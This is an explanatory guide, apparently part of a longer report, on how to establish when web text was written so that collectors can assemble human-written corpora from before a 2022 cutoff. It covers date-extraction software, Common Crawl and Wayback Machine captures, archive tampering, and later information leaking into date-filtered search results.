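Post numbers can help check a post's date. Many blogs and forums number posts in order of creation, and an author who can backdate a post usually can't choose its number. If an archive captured post 5,200 in 2021, then post 5,100 must have existed by then too, even if nobody archived it. However, its author may have edited the text since, and moving the site to new software may renumber every post.

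### How software finds a date

Someone who has only a recent copy of a text, or who needs to know the year it was written, has to rely on declared dates. Finding those dates across millions of pages requires software. Barbaresi (2020) describes *htmldate*, a free program developed for dictionary-makers in Berlin who wanted to know when people first used a word. They needed the best estimate of a page's date rather than proof that the page was older than some limit.

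The source code of htmldate shows the order in which the current version looks for a date. By default it works like this:

1. It checks the web address. If there is a complete date in it, with year, month and day, the program returns that date and stops.
2. It reads the meta tags, which are hidden fields at the top of the page's code, and compares their names with a long list of known ones such as "date_published" and "modified_time".
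3. It checks a separate block of structured data that many sites provide for search engines.
4. It examines parts of the page with labels such as "date", "time" or "publish", then the title, the main heading and any tags that mark a time.
5. It searches the code for full timestamps, then tries image information and the short lines next to the headline.
6. It scans the remaining text for anything that resembles a date. If several candidates are about equally common, it tends to choose the newest. In the last part of this scan, it rejects dates older than the year in the copyright notice.
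7. If nothing else has worked, it uses the copyright year, or failing that, any plausible four-digit year on the page.

The last two steps of htmldate produce guesses, according to its documentation. In the documentation's example, the full scan returned 11 August 2017 for the Creative Commons "about" page, while the faster mode, which skips that scan, returned no date. The program also fills in missing parts of a date, so a page on which it finds only "2022" is dated 1 January 2022. A page from December 2022 that was dated this way would pass a filter with a cutoff of 30 November 2022.

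When a page has both a publication date and a modification date, the default is to prefer the newer one. The documentation is ambiguous about this, but the code is clear, and the guide to turbohtml, a rival program, describes the same default. In the guide's example, a page published on 23 December 2016 and modified on 1 February 2017 gets the 2017 date unless the user asks for the original. Asking for the original is the wrong choice for the date rule because it would admit a 2016 article that someone rewrote in 2024.

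Even the default doesn't fully protect against this, because htmldate checks the address first. If the address contains 2016/12/23, the program returns that date without reading a modification field from 2024. The `deferred_url_extractor` option makes it read the hidden fields before it accepts the date in the address. Anyone who uses htmldate to apply a cutoff should turn this option on.

### How often the software is right

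In Barbaresi's first test, on 225 pages, htmldate found the right day for 88.9 per cent. The most recent results are in htmldate's *Evaluation*, a page of the program's documentation that reports a run on 1,000 pages on 1 June 2026. The best of the other programs found the right day for 68.0 per cent of the pages. The rates given for htmldate's two modes work out to roughly these numbers:

| Mode | Right day | Wrong day | No date |
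|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| Extensive, with the full scan | 903 | 91 | 6 |

The extensive mode therefore supplied about 62 more dates than the fast mode, with 42 more correct dates and 20 more wrong ones. A collector who can accept losing some pages should use the fast mode and discard any page without a date.

Htmldate's extensive mode scored 3.8 percentage points higher in 2026 than in November 2023, when it scored 86.5 per cent, but much of the gain probably comes from changes to the test. Barbaresi's project corrected some of the reference dates between the two tests, and two rival programs whose versions had not changed gained 3.0 and 3.4 points.

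In the comparison in turbohtml's guide, htmldate matched the true date on 89 per cent of 200 news pages, and turbohtml on 85 per cent. This is some reassurance, because a competitor has no reason to favour htmldate. However, the pages came from htmldate's own test collection, so this was not a test on new material. The 1,000-page set is mostly German and includes only pages with a clear date. When a page has no date, the extensive mode will usually return one anyway.

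These tests count a date as wrong whether it is off by two days or ten years. For the size of the errors, the only figures are older and concern a different program, date_guesser. Media Cloud's *Extract publication dates from web pages* reports a test on 400 addresses, 100 from each of four topics:

| Topic | Right within 1 day | Within 7 days | Within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 57 | 61 | 66 |
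| India's Aadhaar identity card | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Donald Trump in 2017 | 79 | 83 | 85 |
| Dessert recipes | 83 | 85 | 87 |

Overall, date_guesser was right to within a day for 73 per cent of the addresses and to within 15 days for 78 per cent. Most of its errors were dates more than 15 days off, missing dates, or dates given to pages that had none. Leaving a two-week margin before the cutoff would do little about these errors.

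A dating error matters to the date rule only if it moves a page across the cutoff. A page from 2015 that the software assigns to 2017 is still correctly kept. But in a recent crawl, where most pages are later than the cutoff, the share of late pages left after filtering can be higher than the error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 pages are later than the cutoff and 300 are earlier, and that the software puts 3 per cent of each group on the wrong side. The filter admits 21 late pages and keeps 291 early ones, so nearly 7 per cent of the resulting collection is late, more than twice the error rate.

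Extracted dates are more dependable for comparing large groups of pages. He and colleagues used htmldate to sort pages from 34,172 websites into those from before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14 per cent of the sites, the detector Binoculars scored the later pages as distinctly more machine-like. When they shuffled the dates within each site at random, only about 1 per cent of sites met the same test, so the dates were evidently right often enough to show the change. But when the researchers needed pages they could treat as human-written, they took them from Common Crawl's October 2014 snapshot and relied on the capture date.

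### How pages come to have the wrong date

The easiest wrong dates to find are publication dates later than the capture, since a crawler can't store an article before it exists. Klimin found this error in 2.9 per cent of his records and suggests that the software had misread the date or that the page had changed. He and colleagues discarded 2.5 per cent of pages because the date htmldate gave was later than the capture or came from a copyright notice.

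Comparing a page's declared date with its capture date can reveal only declared dates that are too late. It misses those that are too early, which are the errors that let late text into a collection. For example, if a page written and captured in 2024 has "2014" at the top, the two dates don't contradict each other.

When a site moves to new software, the import may give every old post the date of the move, and a filter on declared dates then excludes years of early writing. If the import preserves the original dates, they remain correct for posts that nobody has changed. But if an editor rewrites some posts during the move, the new text keeps the old dates and passes the filter.

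Publishers who believe search engines prefer fresh pages sometimes redate an article while changing little or nothing else. The filter then excludes text that was written before 2022. Copying usually has the same effect, since a site that republishes a 2012 recipe in 2024 will normally date it 2024. These errors make a collection smaller but don't add machine-written text to it, and an older crawl may still contain the original.

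Text from 2022 or later can pass the filter when the software picks up an older date that belongs to something else on the page. Media Cloud gives the example of an article from October 2017 with an image whose URL contains 2016/7/4. Date_guesser ignores the image, but a program that used the date in its URL would date the article more than a year too early. The same error could occur with a new article that quotes a court ruling from 1998.

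Numeric dates can also be misread. *Article's publication date extractor*, an overview by the makers of another program, points out that 01/02/2015 is 2 January to an American and 1 February to a European. When htmldate scans the whole page, it reads such dates as day first. An American page from 1 December 2022, written 12/01/2022, would then be dated 12 January 2022 and pass a cutoff of 30 November 2022. So would any American page with a date in this format from the first eleven days of that December. A cutoff of 1 January 2022 avoids this problem because swapping the day and the month never changes the year.

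Time zones cause much smaller errors. Common Crawl records capture times in universal time (UTC), whereas a site often shows the local date. A post published in New York at 8 p.m. on 31 December 2021 has a UTC date of 1 January 2022. A filter may therefore exclude a few hours of text from before the cutoff or include a few hours from after it, depending on which time zone the software uses. Dropping the last two days before the cutoff removes the problem and loses very little text.

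### Default dates and the Google Books case

Databases often fill an empty date field with a default value. If the default is the day of entry, the filter excludes text that was written before 2022 but entered later. If the default is a year well before 2022, the filter can admit text of any age.

Dates in catalogue records can be wrong on a large scale. In 2009, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg found that Google Books, a searchable collection of scanned books, dated a remarkable number of modern books to 1899, including Stephen King's *Christine*, a 1983 novel. When he searched for "internet" in books dated before 1950, he got more than 500 results. A Google manager replied that a Brazilian supplier of catalogue records had used 1899 whenever it had no date, and that this affected about 250,000 books.

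The misdating was unintentional, and a reader who opened the scan of *Christine* could find the right year on its copyright page. But a linguist who filtered the catalogue for nineteenth-century English would have received a great deal of twentieth-century prose, and the same default date would let a book from 2024 pass any 2022 cutoff. Most web pages have nothing as reliable as a printed copyright page to check the date against.

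Default values tend to leave a visible spike. A quarter of a million books from one year is suspicious, and so are many articles from the same minute of the day. Klimin had 44,155 articles with a date but no time, and 38,568 of them ended up in the quarter-hour that begins at midnight UTC. Counting the items in a collection by year, then by day, will expose the worst defaults without anyone having to read the text.

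### An arXiv number from 2021 with text from 2024

arXiv assigns each paper a number that the author can't choose and that shows when arXiv first received the paper. For example, a number that begins with 2103 means March 2021. Authors can replace a paper at any time, but the number stays the same. Suppose a physicist submits a paper in March 2021, corrects an equation that June, and in May 2024 has a chatbot polish the whole text before she uploads it again. The address with the plain number now leads to the 2024 text.

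ArXiv keeps all three versions and lists the date of each, and a reader can request one by adding v1, v2 or v3 to the paper's arXiv number. Each date is arXiv's own record of when it received that text, so the text was written no later than that date, much as with a capture date. The collector should download the last version from before the cutoff, here v2 from June 2021.

The same problem affects abstracts. ArXiv's bulk catalogue lists the dates of all versions but includes only the newest abstract. A study that sorted these abstracts by first submission date would label some text written in 2024 as text from 2021. If downloading old versions is too much work, the collector can drop every paper whose newest version is later than the cutoff. This excludes all text written after the cutoff, along with some written before it.

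### The dates in order of strength

If a document has no capture date before the cutoff and its declared dates disagree, the latest declared date is the safest to use because it is the least likely to predate a revision, though it is still unverified. The table ranks the dates by how well each one supports the conclusion that the text in the collected copy was written before the cutoff.

| Date | What it establishes | Main weakness |
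|---|---|---|
| Capture time in a crawl record or archive | These words existed by then | Depends on the archive's records, and on taking the text from that copy |
| Date of one version on a site that keeps every version, such as arXiv | The text of that version existed by then | The usual address leads to the newest version |
| Name of a crawl snapshot | The crawler stored the pages at about that time | Can be off by days or weeks |
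| Release date of a dataset | The contents existed by then, if nobody has added to them | Later additions under the same name |
| Post number | The post existed before a later-numbered one that an archive captured | The author may have edited the text, or the site may have renumbered its posts |
| Last-Modified header | The server's claim about when the file last changed | Most pages lack it, and some servers set it wrongly |
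| Modification date in the page's code or sitemap | The site's claim about its last change | The owner can set it freely or forget to update it |
| Date in the web address | Roughly when the page first went up, if the owner is honest | Stays the same when the text changes |
| Publication date in the page's code or near the headline | The site's claim about when it published the page | Stays the same when the text changes, and the owner can choose any date |
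| Copyright year, or a year found by scanning the text | Very little | May have nothing to do with the article |

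## Taking old text from crawls and web archives

Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine record a capture time for every copy they store, so either can supply text from before the cutoff. Common Crawl is useful for collecting millions of pages when it doesn't much matter which ones. The Wayback Machine is better for particular sites because it often has many copies of the same page. With either, the text and the capture time must come from the same copy.

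### Reading a page out of Common Crawl

Common Crawl packs the pages it fetches into large compressed files in a format called WARC. Each page has its own record, with the capture time near the top and the page's HTML (the code that a browser turns into a visible page) underneath. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* explains how to find a record. Each snapshot has its own index and no index covers them all, so the collector first has to choose snapshots. With a cutoff of 1 January 2022, any snapshot up to CC-MAIN-2021-49 will do. The steps for a single page are then:

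1. Look up the page's address in the snapshot's index. Besides the capture time, each line of the result gives the server's status code, the language and a checksum, along with the name of the WARC file, the position where the record starts (the offset) and the record's length.
2. Discard any capture whose status code isn't 200, the code for a page that the server delivered normally.
3. Download only the bytes that contain the record, and decompress them.
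4. Read the line labelled WARC-Date and compare it with the index and the cutoff.
5. Extract the text from the HTML in that same record, and save the capture time, file name and offset with it.

*Retrieving text*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, includes an index entry from the 2017 snapshot CC-MAIN-2017-34. The entry is for a capture of Common Crawl's terms of use, with the timestamp 20170824102900, which is 10:29:00 on 24 August 2017. The record's offset is 91,300,676 and its length is 7,058, so the collector downloads only bytes 91,300,676 to 91,307,733, about seven kilobytes, instead of the whole file. The capture time falls between the two times in the file's name, 10:15:32 and 12:15:32 on the same day, as it should.

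A single snapshot can contain several captures of the same address. When Common Crawl looked up its own "get started" page in an October 2025 snapshot, the index returned two captures, made two days apart, with different checksums. A note that a text came from "the October snapshot" would therefore not identify which capture was used.

Looking up pages one at a time is fine for a few thousand addresses, and Common Crawl's servers now accept these requests from a script in an ordinary web page. For larger jobs, an older mailing-list thread, *extract data using offset value in CDX API*, asks people to read the index and WARC files directly rather than use the index server "at scale", because the server is one small machine.

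The last step, extraction, affects which pages end up in the collection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that people use to sabotage AI training, and reproduced the software that filters Common Crawl for several public collections. One collection, FineWeb, uses an extractor that discards lists of links as navigation, whereas the reproduced C4 pipeline kept all the text on the page. When the researchers raised the number of links on their test pages from 5 to 60, the share that passed C4's filters fell from 49.2 to 28.6 per cent, while FineWeb's share stayed at 91.9 per cent. The original records are worth keeping because they let collectors correct a poor choice of extractor later.

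A crawl record may not contain the page's text. Zhang and colleagues found a site that assembled its content in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl had stored the page without the content. Another site had returned only messages saying that the crawler was making too many requests. An index entry shows that the crawler contacted an address, but the collector has to check that the record contains the text.

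### Ready-made collections that keep the capture time

Many people prefer to start from a collection that has already been extracted and filtered. The date rule works for such a collection if each document has a capture time, or if all the text comes from snapshots before the cutoff. FineWeb, C4 and RefinedWeb, all made from Common Crawl, include a capture time for each document. OpenWebText is usually distributed as bare text, so its users have to rely on its 2019 release date.

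Zhang and colleagues provide a useful check on FineWeb's timestamps. They were tracing the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of pages generated with a Markov chain, a method early web spammers also used. They searched two of FineWeb's 2025 snapshots, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture to the second, so the FineWeb document and the archived page came from the same fetch. This shows that a collector can use the timestamp to find the original record, though one match can't show that every FineWeb timestamp is right.

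A 2022 cutoff would exclude this page, since the crawler captured it in 2025. More worryingly, the page had passed FineWeb's filters. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", yet the language filter scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Zhang and colleagues ran the maze's archived pages through their copy of FineWeb's filters, and only 3.0 per cent passed, compared with 69.1 per cent of pages from a similar trap that a blogger had built. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's page format and filled it with their own Markov text, 91.9 per cent passed. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut this to 16.4 per cent.

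The filters evidently depended more on the format of the pages than on whether the text made sense. Markov generators are much older than ChatGPT, so an old snapshot may also contain pages like these. A collector can't assume that cleaning a collection removed its machine-written pages.

Filtering also removes human writing, and it removes some kinds more than others. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,000 pieces of technical documentation from seven open-source software projects and found that C4's filters kept 55.3 per cent of them, while FineWeb's kept 0.3 per cent. The main cause was a rule that most words must contain a letter, which documentation full of numbers and symbols often fails. The raw snapshot is therefore a better source than the filtered data for studying how programmers explained software in 2019.

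Removing duplicates can also change a text's recorded date. If a collection's makers find the same article in snapshots from 2019 and 2024 and keep only the later copy, a pre-2022 filter will discard the article even though it was online in 2019.

### Building a collection from the Wayback Machine

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) is a good example of building a collection from the Wayback Machine because it reports how many sites survived each filter. It compares human-written company blog posts with versions written by five language models. The human-written set contains 2,250 posts from 268 company domains, all captured between 2008 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

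| Step | What remained | Skew it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Combine four public lists of companies | 15,075 domains | Start-ups and fast-growing firms, many of them American |
| Two LLM judges check whether each company fits the study | 94.3% of those | Firms that sell to other businesses and might attract customers through search |
| Require at least 25 article addresses archived before 30 November 2022 | 698 domains | Firms that published a lot and that the archive visited |
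| Check five posts per domain for language, type and length | 307 domains | English-language informational articles |
| Apply industry quotas, with software capped at 40% | 306 domains | Little further change |
| Fetch the posts, then filter by length, language, type and duplication | 2,250 posts from 268 domains | No posts under 600 or over 2,500 words |

The archive requirement accounted for most of the removals, leaving roughly one domain in twenty. It makes sense to skip a site with only two archived posts, but the requirement excludes companies that rarely posted and those whose blogs the archive missed. The mix of companies changed a great deal during filtering. Firms from the directory of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, made up 23 per cent of the starting domains but supplied 57 per cent of the final posts. Firms from the Inc. 5000, a magazine's list of fast-growing American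 companies, went from 66 per cent of the domains to 34 per cent of the posts. Madler doesn't say which filter caused the change. He limited how many posts one company could supply, and the largest contributor supplied 1.3 per cent of the collection, so a few enormous blogs can't explain it.

A domain could have 25 archived addresses and still yield no usable text. Of the 306 selected domains, 40 had no qualifying article that Madler could fetch, and the content filters removed everything from another two. He added four replacement domains from those that had qualified earlier. Starting with more sites than needed would allow for such losses in a similar collection.

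The posts are also mostly recent, because Madler collected as many as he could from just before ChatGPT's release. Snapshots from 2020 to 2022 account for 75.5 per cent of the posts. Those from 2022 alone account for 33.6 per cent, so moving the cutoff to 1 January 2022 would remove about 750 posts. That is probably worth doing, because the GPT-3 copywriting services were selling this kind of post.

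Madler's extraction software kept the page title for some posts and dropped it for others, while the AI-written versions all began with a title and most had headings, lists or bold text. A program comparing the two groups could have learned to recognise the formatting instead of the writing. Madler tested for this by changing only the format of some posts, and discarded the 11 measurements that changed too much. Anyone comparing old archived text with new LLM output will face the same problem.

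Madler runs a company that helps businesses appear in AI search results, so he has a commercial interest in the study's claims about detecting AI text. That interest matters less for the collection, because other researchers can rebuild it and check the capture times. He doesn't redistribute the posts, which are under copyright, but he has published the list of sampled pages and a program that fetches them again.

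### When the archive returns a later copy

If the Wayback Machine has no copy of a page from the requested date, it returns the nearest one, which may be later. In an example from the Internet Archive's documentation, a request for a page as of 20060101 (1 January 2006) returns a copy timestamped 20060101064348, or 6:43:48 that morning. A collector whose cutoff is the start of 1 January 2006 would have to reject this copy, because the crawler fetched it nearly seven hours after the cutoff.

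The gap can be much wider. Suppose the archive has copies of a page from March 2020 and 10 February 2022, and a program requests 31 December 2021. The February copy is nearer, so the program receives text from almost six weeks after the cutoff. If the program then saves the requested date instead of the copy's date, users of the collection won't be able to see the mistake.

A program can check the returned timestamp with a simple numeric comparison. For a cutoff of 1 January 2022, the timestamp must be smaller than 20220101000000. If the program takes the timestamp from the archived page's address, it must use the final address after any redirects.

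Searching the Wayback Machine's index of captures is better than making nearest-copy requests. The index is much like Common Crawl's, and a program can use it to list all the copies of a page up to a given date, then choose one. *Downloading from the Internet Archive*, a guide for people preserving public-health data, recommends this index for custom download scripts. The latest copy before the cutoff will usually have the most text, but an earlier one is less likely to contain text from GPT-3.

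According to *Wayback machine*, another version of the documentation, an empty reply can mean that the archive has no copy or that the copy is currently inaccessible. A program should therefore retry empty replies later, or it will miss pages that were only temporarily unavailable.

### Pages assembled from several captures

An archived page may never have existed in the form shown on screen, even if its timestamp is correct. Browsers load images, style sheets and scripts as separate files, and the archive supplies the copy of each that is closest in date. The date at the top applies only to the main HTML file. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel found in 2015 that at most about one in five archived pages was both complete and made up of parts that could have appeared together. Brunelle has described a related fault, in which a script in an old page loads current material, such as a new advertisement,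 from the live web.

An archived page may show the wrong photograph or typeface, but this doesn't affect the extracted text. Text from outside the main HTML file is riskier because it may have been captured later. It can include comments, a panel of headlines or an article that a script fetches after the page opens. A program that opens the archived page in a browser and copies all the visible text may combine a 2019 article with comments from 2024.

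The remedy, as before, is to take the text from the stored HTML. In the Wayback Machine, adding "id_" after the timestamp in a page's address returns the file as the crawler received it, without the archive's toolbar or altered links. This file will lack any text loaded by a script. If that text is essential, the collector can retrieve the file containing it separately and check that file's capture time too.

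Reading the stored HTML also protects against an attack that Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated in 2017, in which an outsider changes what visitors see in an old archived page without breaking into the archive. For example, the page may load a script from a domain that has since expired, and the archive may never have copied that script. Someone can buy the domain, put a new script there and have the archive capture it. The archive may then supply the new script as the nearest copy, and the script can rewrite the page on the visitor's screen without changing the stored HTML.

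### When the archive's own copy changes

The operator of an archive can change the stored files. This appears to have happened at archive.today, which saves pages at users' request and has no connection with the Internet Archive. In January 2026, the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood Jani Patokallio's blog with requests. Patokallio had investigated who ran the site. Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to stop linking to archive.today when they found evidence on 18 February that its operator had altered some archived pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that Patokallio's name had replaced an alias used by the operator. According to Tom's Hardware, the altered pages were snapshots of someone else's blog post that Patokallio had referred to.

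Two days later, the editors decided to remove the English Wikipedia's links to the site, which numbered almost 700,000. The evidence for alteration is good, but it concerns very few pages. The news reports rely mainly on what Wikipedia's editors found, and heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* says only that the operator "apparently" corrupted the snapshots. In the comments below Mitchsavl's article, one reader objected that a single unusual case didn't show a general willingness to tamper. Nothing suggests that the site has rewritten old text in bulk or added LLM output. But its operator could evidently change a page and leave the old capture date in place, so collectors should use another archive when they can.

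A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal some changes because altering even one letter of the file produces a different code. Common Crawl stores a checksum for each page in both its index and the WARC record. Zhang and colleagues checked their archived pages against these codes before analysing them. A match rules out a damaged download or a mix-up between two captures, but not tampering by the archive, because anyone who controls both the pages and the index can change them together. A copy of the index that someone else downloaded in 2021 would be much better evidence, since the archive's operator can't alter it.

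A second archive offers similar protection. If Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine both have a paragraph in copies made before the cutoff, a false record in one of them can't account for its date. Comparing the extracted text is better than comparing checksums, which will differ if the two copies contain different advertisements. The captures also have to be independent. A Wayback Machine page saved to archive.today, for instance, adds no evidence for the date.

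Checking every page against a second archive is practical for a collection the size of Madler's, but a collection of a hundred million pages needs a random sample. Many genuine pages will be in only one of the archives, so a missing second copy is no reason to reject a page. A page is suspect if both archives captured it at about the same time and the copies differ in ways that ordinary editing wouldn't explain.

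## Old addresses fetched again after the cutoff

A collector can easily find old web addresses, such as a list of links from 2019 or thousands of results that a search engine dates to before 2022. But following those links today returns the current text, which the owner may have rewritten after the cutoff. Treating that text as pre-2022 is probably the easiest mistake to make with the date rule, because the addresses really are old.

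### One page fetched four ways

Suppose a hiking club publishes a guide to a mountain hut in June 2017, and Common Crawl stores a copy in January 2020. In 2024 the club's secretary has a chatbot rewrite the guide in a friendlier tone, adds the new prices, and saves the result at the same address, leaving the date "June 2017" at the top. In 2026 four people collecting human-written text each get the guide in a different way.

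| How the collector gets the page | Why it looks old | Text that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| From Common Crawl's January 2020 snapshot | The capture date is 2020 | The club's own text |
| From a new crawl in 2026 | "June 2017" is at the top | The chatbot's version |
| From a Google search for pages from before 2022 | Google dates the address to 2017 | The chatbot's version |
| By downloading every link on a list from 2019 | The list is from 2019 | The chatbot's version, or an error message if the page has gone |

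A filter on capture dates would reject both the new crawl and the download from the link list, since both took place in 2026. But someone who thinks of the download as "the 2019 collection" would see no reason to apply the filter.

The search result is more misleading, because the collector did ask for old pages. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that a search engine gives each address a single date, which it estimates from some combination of when the page was created, when the engine first indexed it and the dates in its text. Their example is Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for a stock. The address and its date are old, but the table runs up to whatever day the reader asks about. A date limit on a search therefore selects addresses by their estimated dates, but the links still lead to the live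 pages.

### An audit of 73,000 search results

The best measurements of this problem come from people who test how well language models predict events. To avoid waiting months for outcomes, they ask a model questions that have already been settled and let it search only for material from before each question opened. If later text gets through, the model can look up the answer.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warned that the date limits on Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing were too unreliable to exclude later information. They gave examples rather than counts. In one, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

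El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) provided the counts in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 settled questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google with its "before:" operator and on DuckDuckGo with its date range, using the day each question opened as the cutoff. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. They then downloaded the pages behind the results, 38,879 from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo.

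Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged every page. It received the question, the answer, the cutoff and the page's text, and decided whether the page contained anything that was not public before the cutoff. It also scored how much the later information would help someone answer the question. The instructions explained the scores with an invented question about whether countries X and Y would ratify a treaty by 2024:

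| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No later information, or nothing relevant | "Copyright 2024" |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group |
| 2 | A weak hint | Country X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | A major clue, or the answer to part of the question | Country X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry shows that X ratified the treaty and that Y is not eligible to |

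The judge found later information in 33.2 per cent of the Google pages and 34.5 per cent of the DuckDuckGo pages. The share was higher for older cutoffs:

| Year of the cutoff | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

None of the questions opened in 2024. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that pages found with an earlier cutoff have had more time to add new material. Only the figures for 2021 and 2022 matter for the date rule, since its usual cutoffs fall at the end of those years.

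Google searches returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41.0 per cent of the forecasting questions, and DuckDuckGo searches did so for 54.8 per cent. Including pages with major clues raises the shares to 71.0 and 81.2 per cent.

### How far to trust the judge

Two people scored 134 of the pages by the same rules, reviewed each other's work and settled their disagreements. The model's score matched theirs on 76.1 per cent of these pages, with 0 and 1 treated as one score. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when there are none, was 0.85, so most of the model's disagreements were by a single step.

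That is decent agreement, but El Lahib and colleagues used the same labelled pages to check their instructions while refining them, so the model might agree less well with people on fresh pages. The agreement also covers only the scores. The 33.2 and 34.5 per cent depend on the model's yes-or-no decision about later information, which they don't report checking separately. The model could have answered yes for a page whose only new text was the year in its copyright notice.

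A forecasting test confirms that many of the flagged pages contained real news from after the cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 and measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The model's error was 0.24 both with no pages and with pages that had no later information, but it fell to 0.11 with pages the judge had scored 3 or 4. The judge knew the answers when it scored the pages, so it may have given higher scores to pages that pointed to the correct answer, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

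*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) includes a better check on false alarms. In September 2026, Tao, Li and Fan began recording what four commercial search services returned for questions that were still open. They later repeated some of the searches for 60 questions that had since been settled, and used a language model to check both sets of results for later information. The model found some in 3 per cent of one service's original results, where there should have been almost none. In the repeated results from the three services that could filter by date, it found later information in 31 to 42 per cent without the filter and 17 to 27 per cent with it.

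Date filters remove some later text, but they miss a good deal of it within weeks. One reason is that most pages have no usable date. Only 36.8 per cent of the documents Tao and colleagues collected had one. A filter must therefore either reject most of the web or accept most of its results without checking their dates.

### Edited pages, new sidebars and wrong dates

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which information from after the cutoff got into date-filtered search results. The simplest is that a page was edited after the cutoff. One question, with a cutoff of 11 November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter returned a database of North Korean launches run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The institute first published the page in 2017 and kept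 adding launches through 2023. A collector who wanted the 2021 text would need a copy stored before the cutoff. Deleting the entries for 2022 and 2023 wouldn't be enough, because the institute could have reworded any other part of the page in the meantime.

The same question returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing later than the cutoff, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. This is the least serious case for someone collecting text, because extraction software that removes menus may also remove the box. Paleka and colleagues point out that comments and advertisements can add new text in the same way.

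A wrong date is harder to deal with. For a question about new NATO members, the search returned a page that listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining in 2023 and events from 2024. Date-extraction software wouldn't have helped, because it would have found the 2020 date.

A search with a cutoff of October 2021 returned CNN's timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025. The question was whether the two countries would be at war by 2024, and the timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one. The judge could give pages that revealed the answer by omission a score of 3 at most. For someone collecting human-written text, only the page's date matters. Its address contains "2025/06", so the filter had apparently let in an entire page from more than three years after the cutoff.

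Even if every word on the results pages is old, the choice of pages may reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, a year before the pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The researchers suspect that Google ranks old pages by what people care about now. A linguist who used such a search to sample writing about Wuhan from 2018 could find far too many mentions of virology, even if all the text was written that year.

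### From later facts to LLM-written text

El Lahib and colleagues looked for later facts, which don't show who wrote the sentences containing them. Researchers at the institute in Washington may have typed every line about the 2023 launches. The audit can also miss text written by a chatbot. The hiking club's new page would have failed the audit because of its 2024 prices. If the secretary had asked only for a friendlier version and left the prices alone, a chatbot would still have written the whole page, but the audit would have found nothing.

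Getting from these figures to the share of pages with LLM-written text takes a second number:

share of pages changed after the cutoff × share of changed pages that contain LLM-written text.

The audit's results for 2021 and 2022 suggest about 46 per cent for the first factor. The audit provides no estimate of the second, so this example assumes 10 per cent. Then 0.46 × 0.10 = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent of all pages. In a collection of a million pages, 46,000 would contain text from a language model, even though every address predates the cutoff.

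This estimate depends on the assumed 10 per cent. If about 24 per cent of changed pages had LLM-written text, the rate Visokay and colleagues estimate for the whole web in August 2026, the result would be 11 per cent. If 2 per cent did, it would be under 1 per cent. The estimate also counts a page with one LLM-written sentence the same as a page that a chatbot rewrote entirely, so the LLM-written share of words would be lower than the share of pages.

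For most collections, 46 per cent is probably too high as well. The Metaculus questions were about topics such as missiles, wars and alliances, and people who run pages on those subjects have to keep them up to date. They have much less reason to update a recipe or a guide to fixing a bicycle. The search queries were also designed to find pages that would help with a forecast. Some of the 46 per cent will also be pages like CNN's timeline, which didn't exist until after the cutoff and so can't be on a genuine list of links from 2019.

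The audit can also undercount changed pages. It misses any rewriting that adds no new facts, which may be what people ask chatbots to do. On pages longer than about 5,000 words, the judge saw only selected passages and could have missed newer information in the rest. A collector with a particular list of links can avoid relying on the 46 per cent figure by sampling a few hundred addresses at random and comparing each live page with an archived copy from before the cutoff. This comparison will also detect rewriting that added no facts.

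### Wikipedia and forums

Most articles on the live English Wikipedia have old addresses, but editors can change the text at any time. An article from 2005 may include a paragraph that someone added last week. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites detector-based estimates that AI-generated text makes up a growing share of newly created articles. English Wikipedia now allows such text only under narrow conditions. Its editors have organised a cleanup project and can quickly delete LLM-generated pages that nobody has reviewed.

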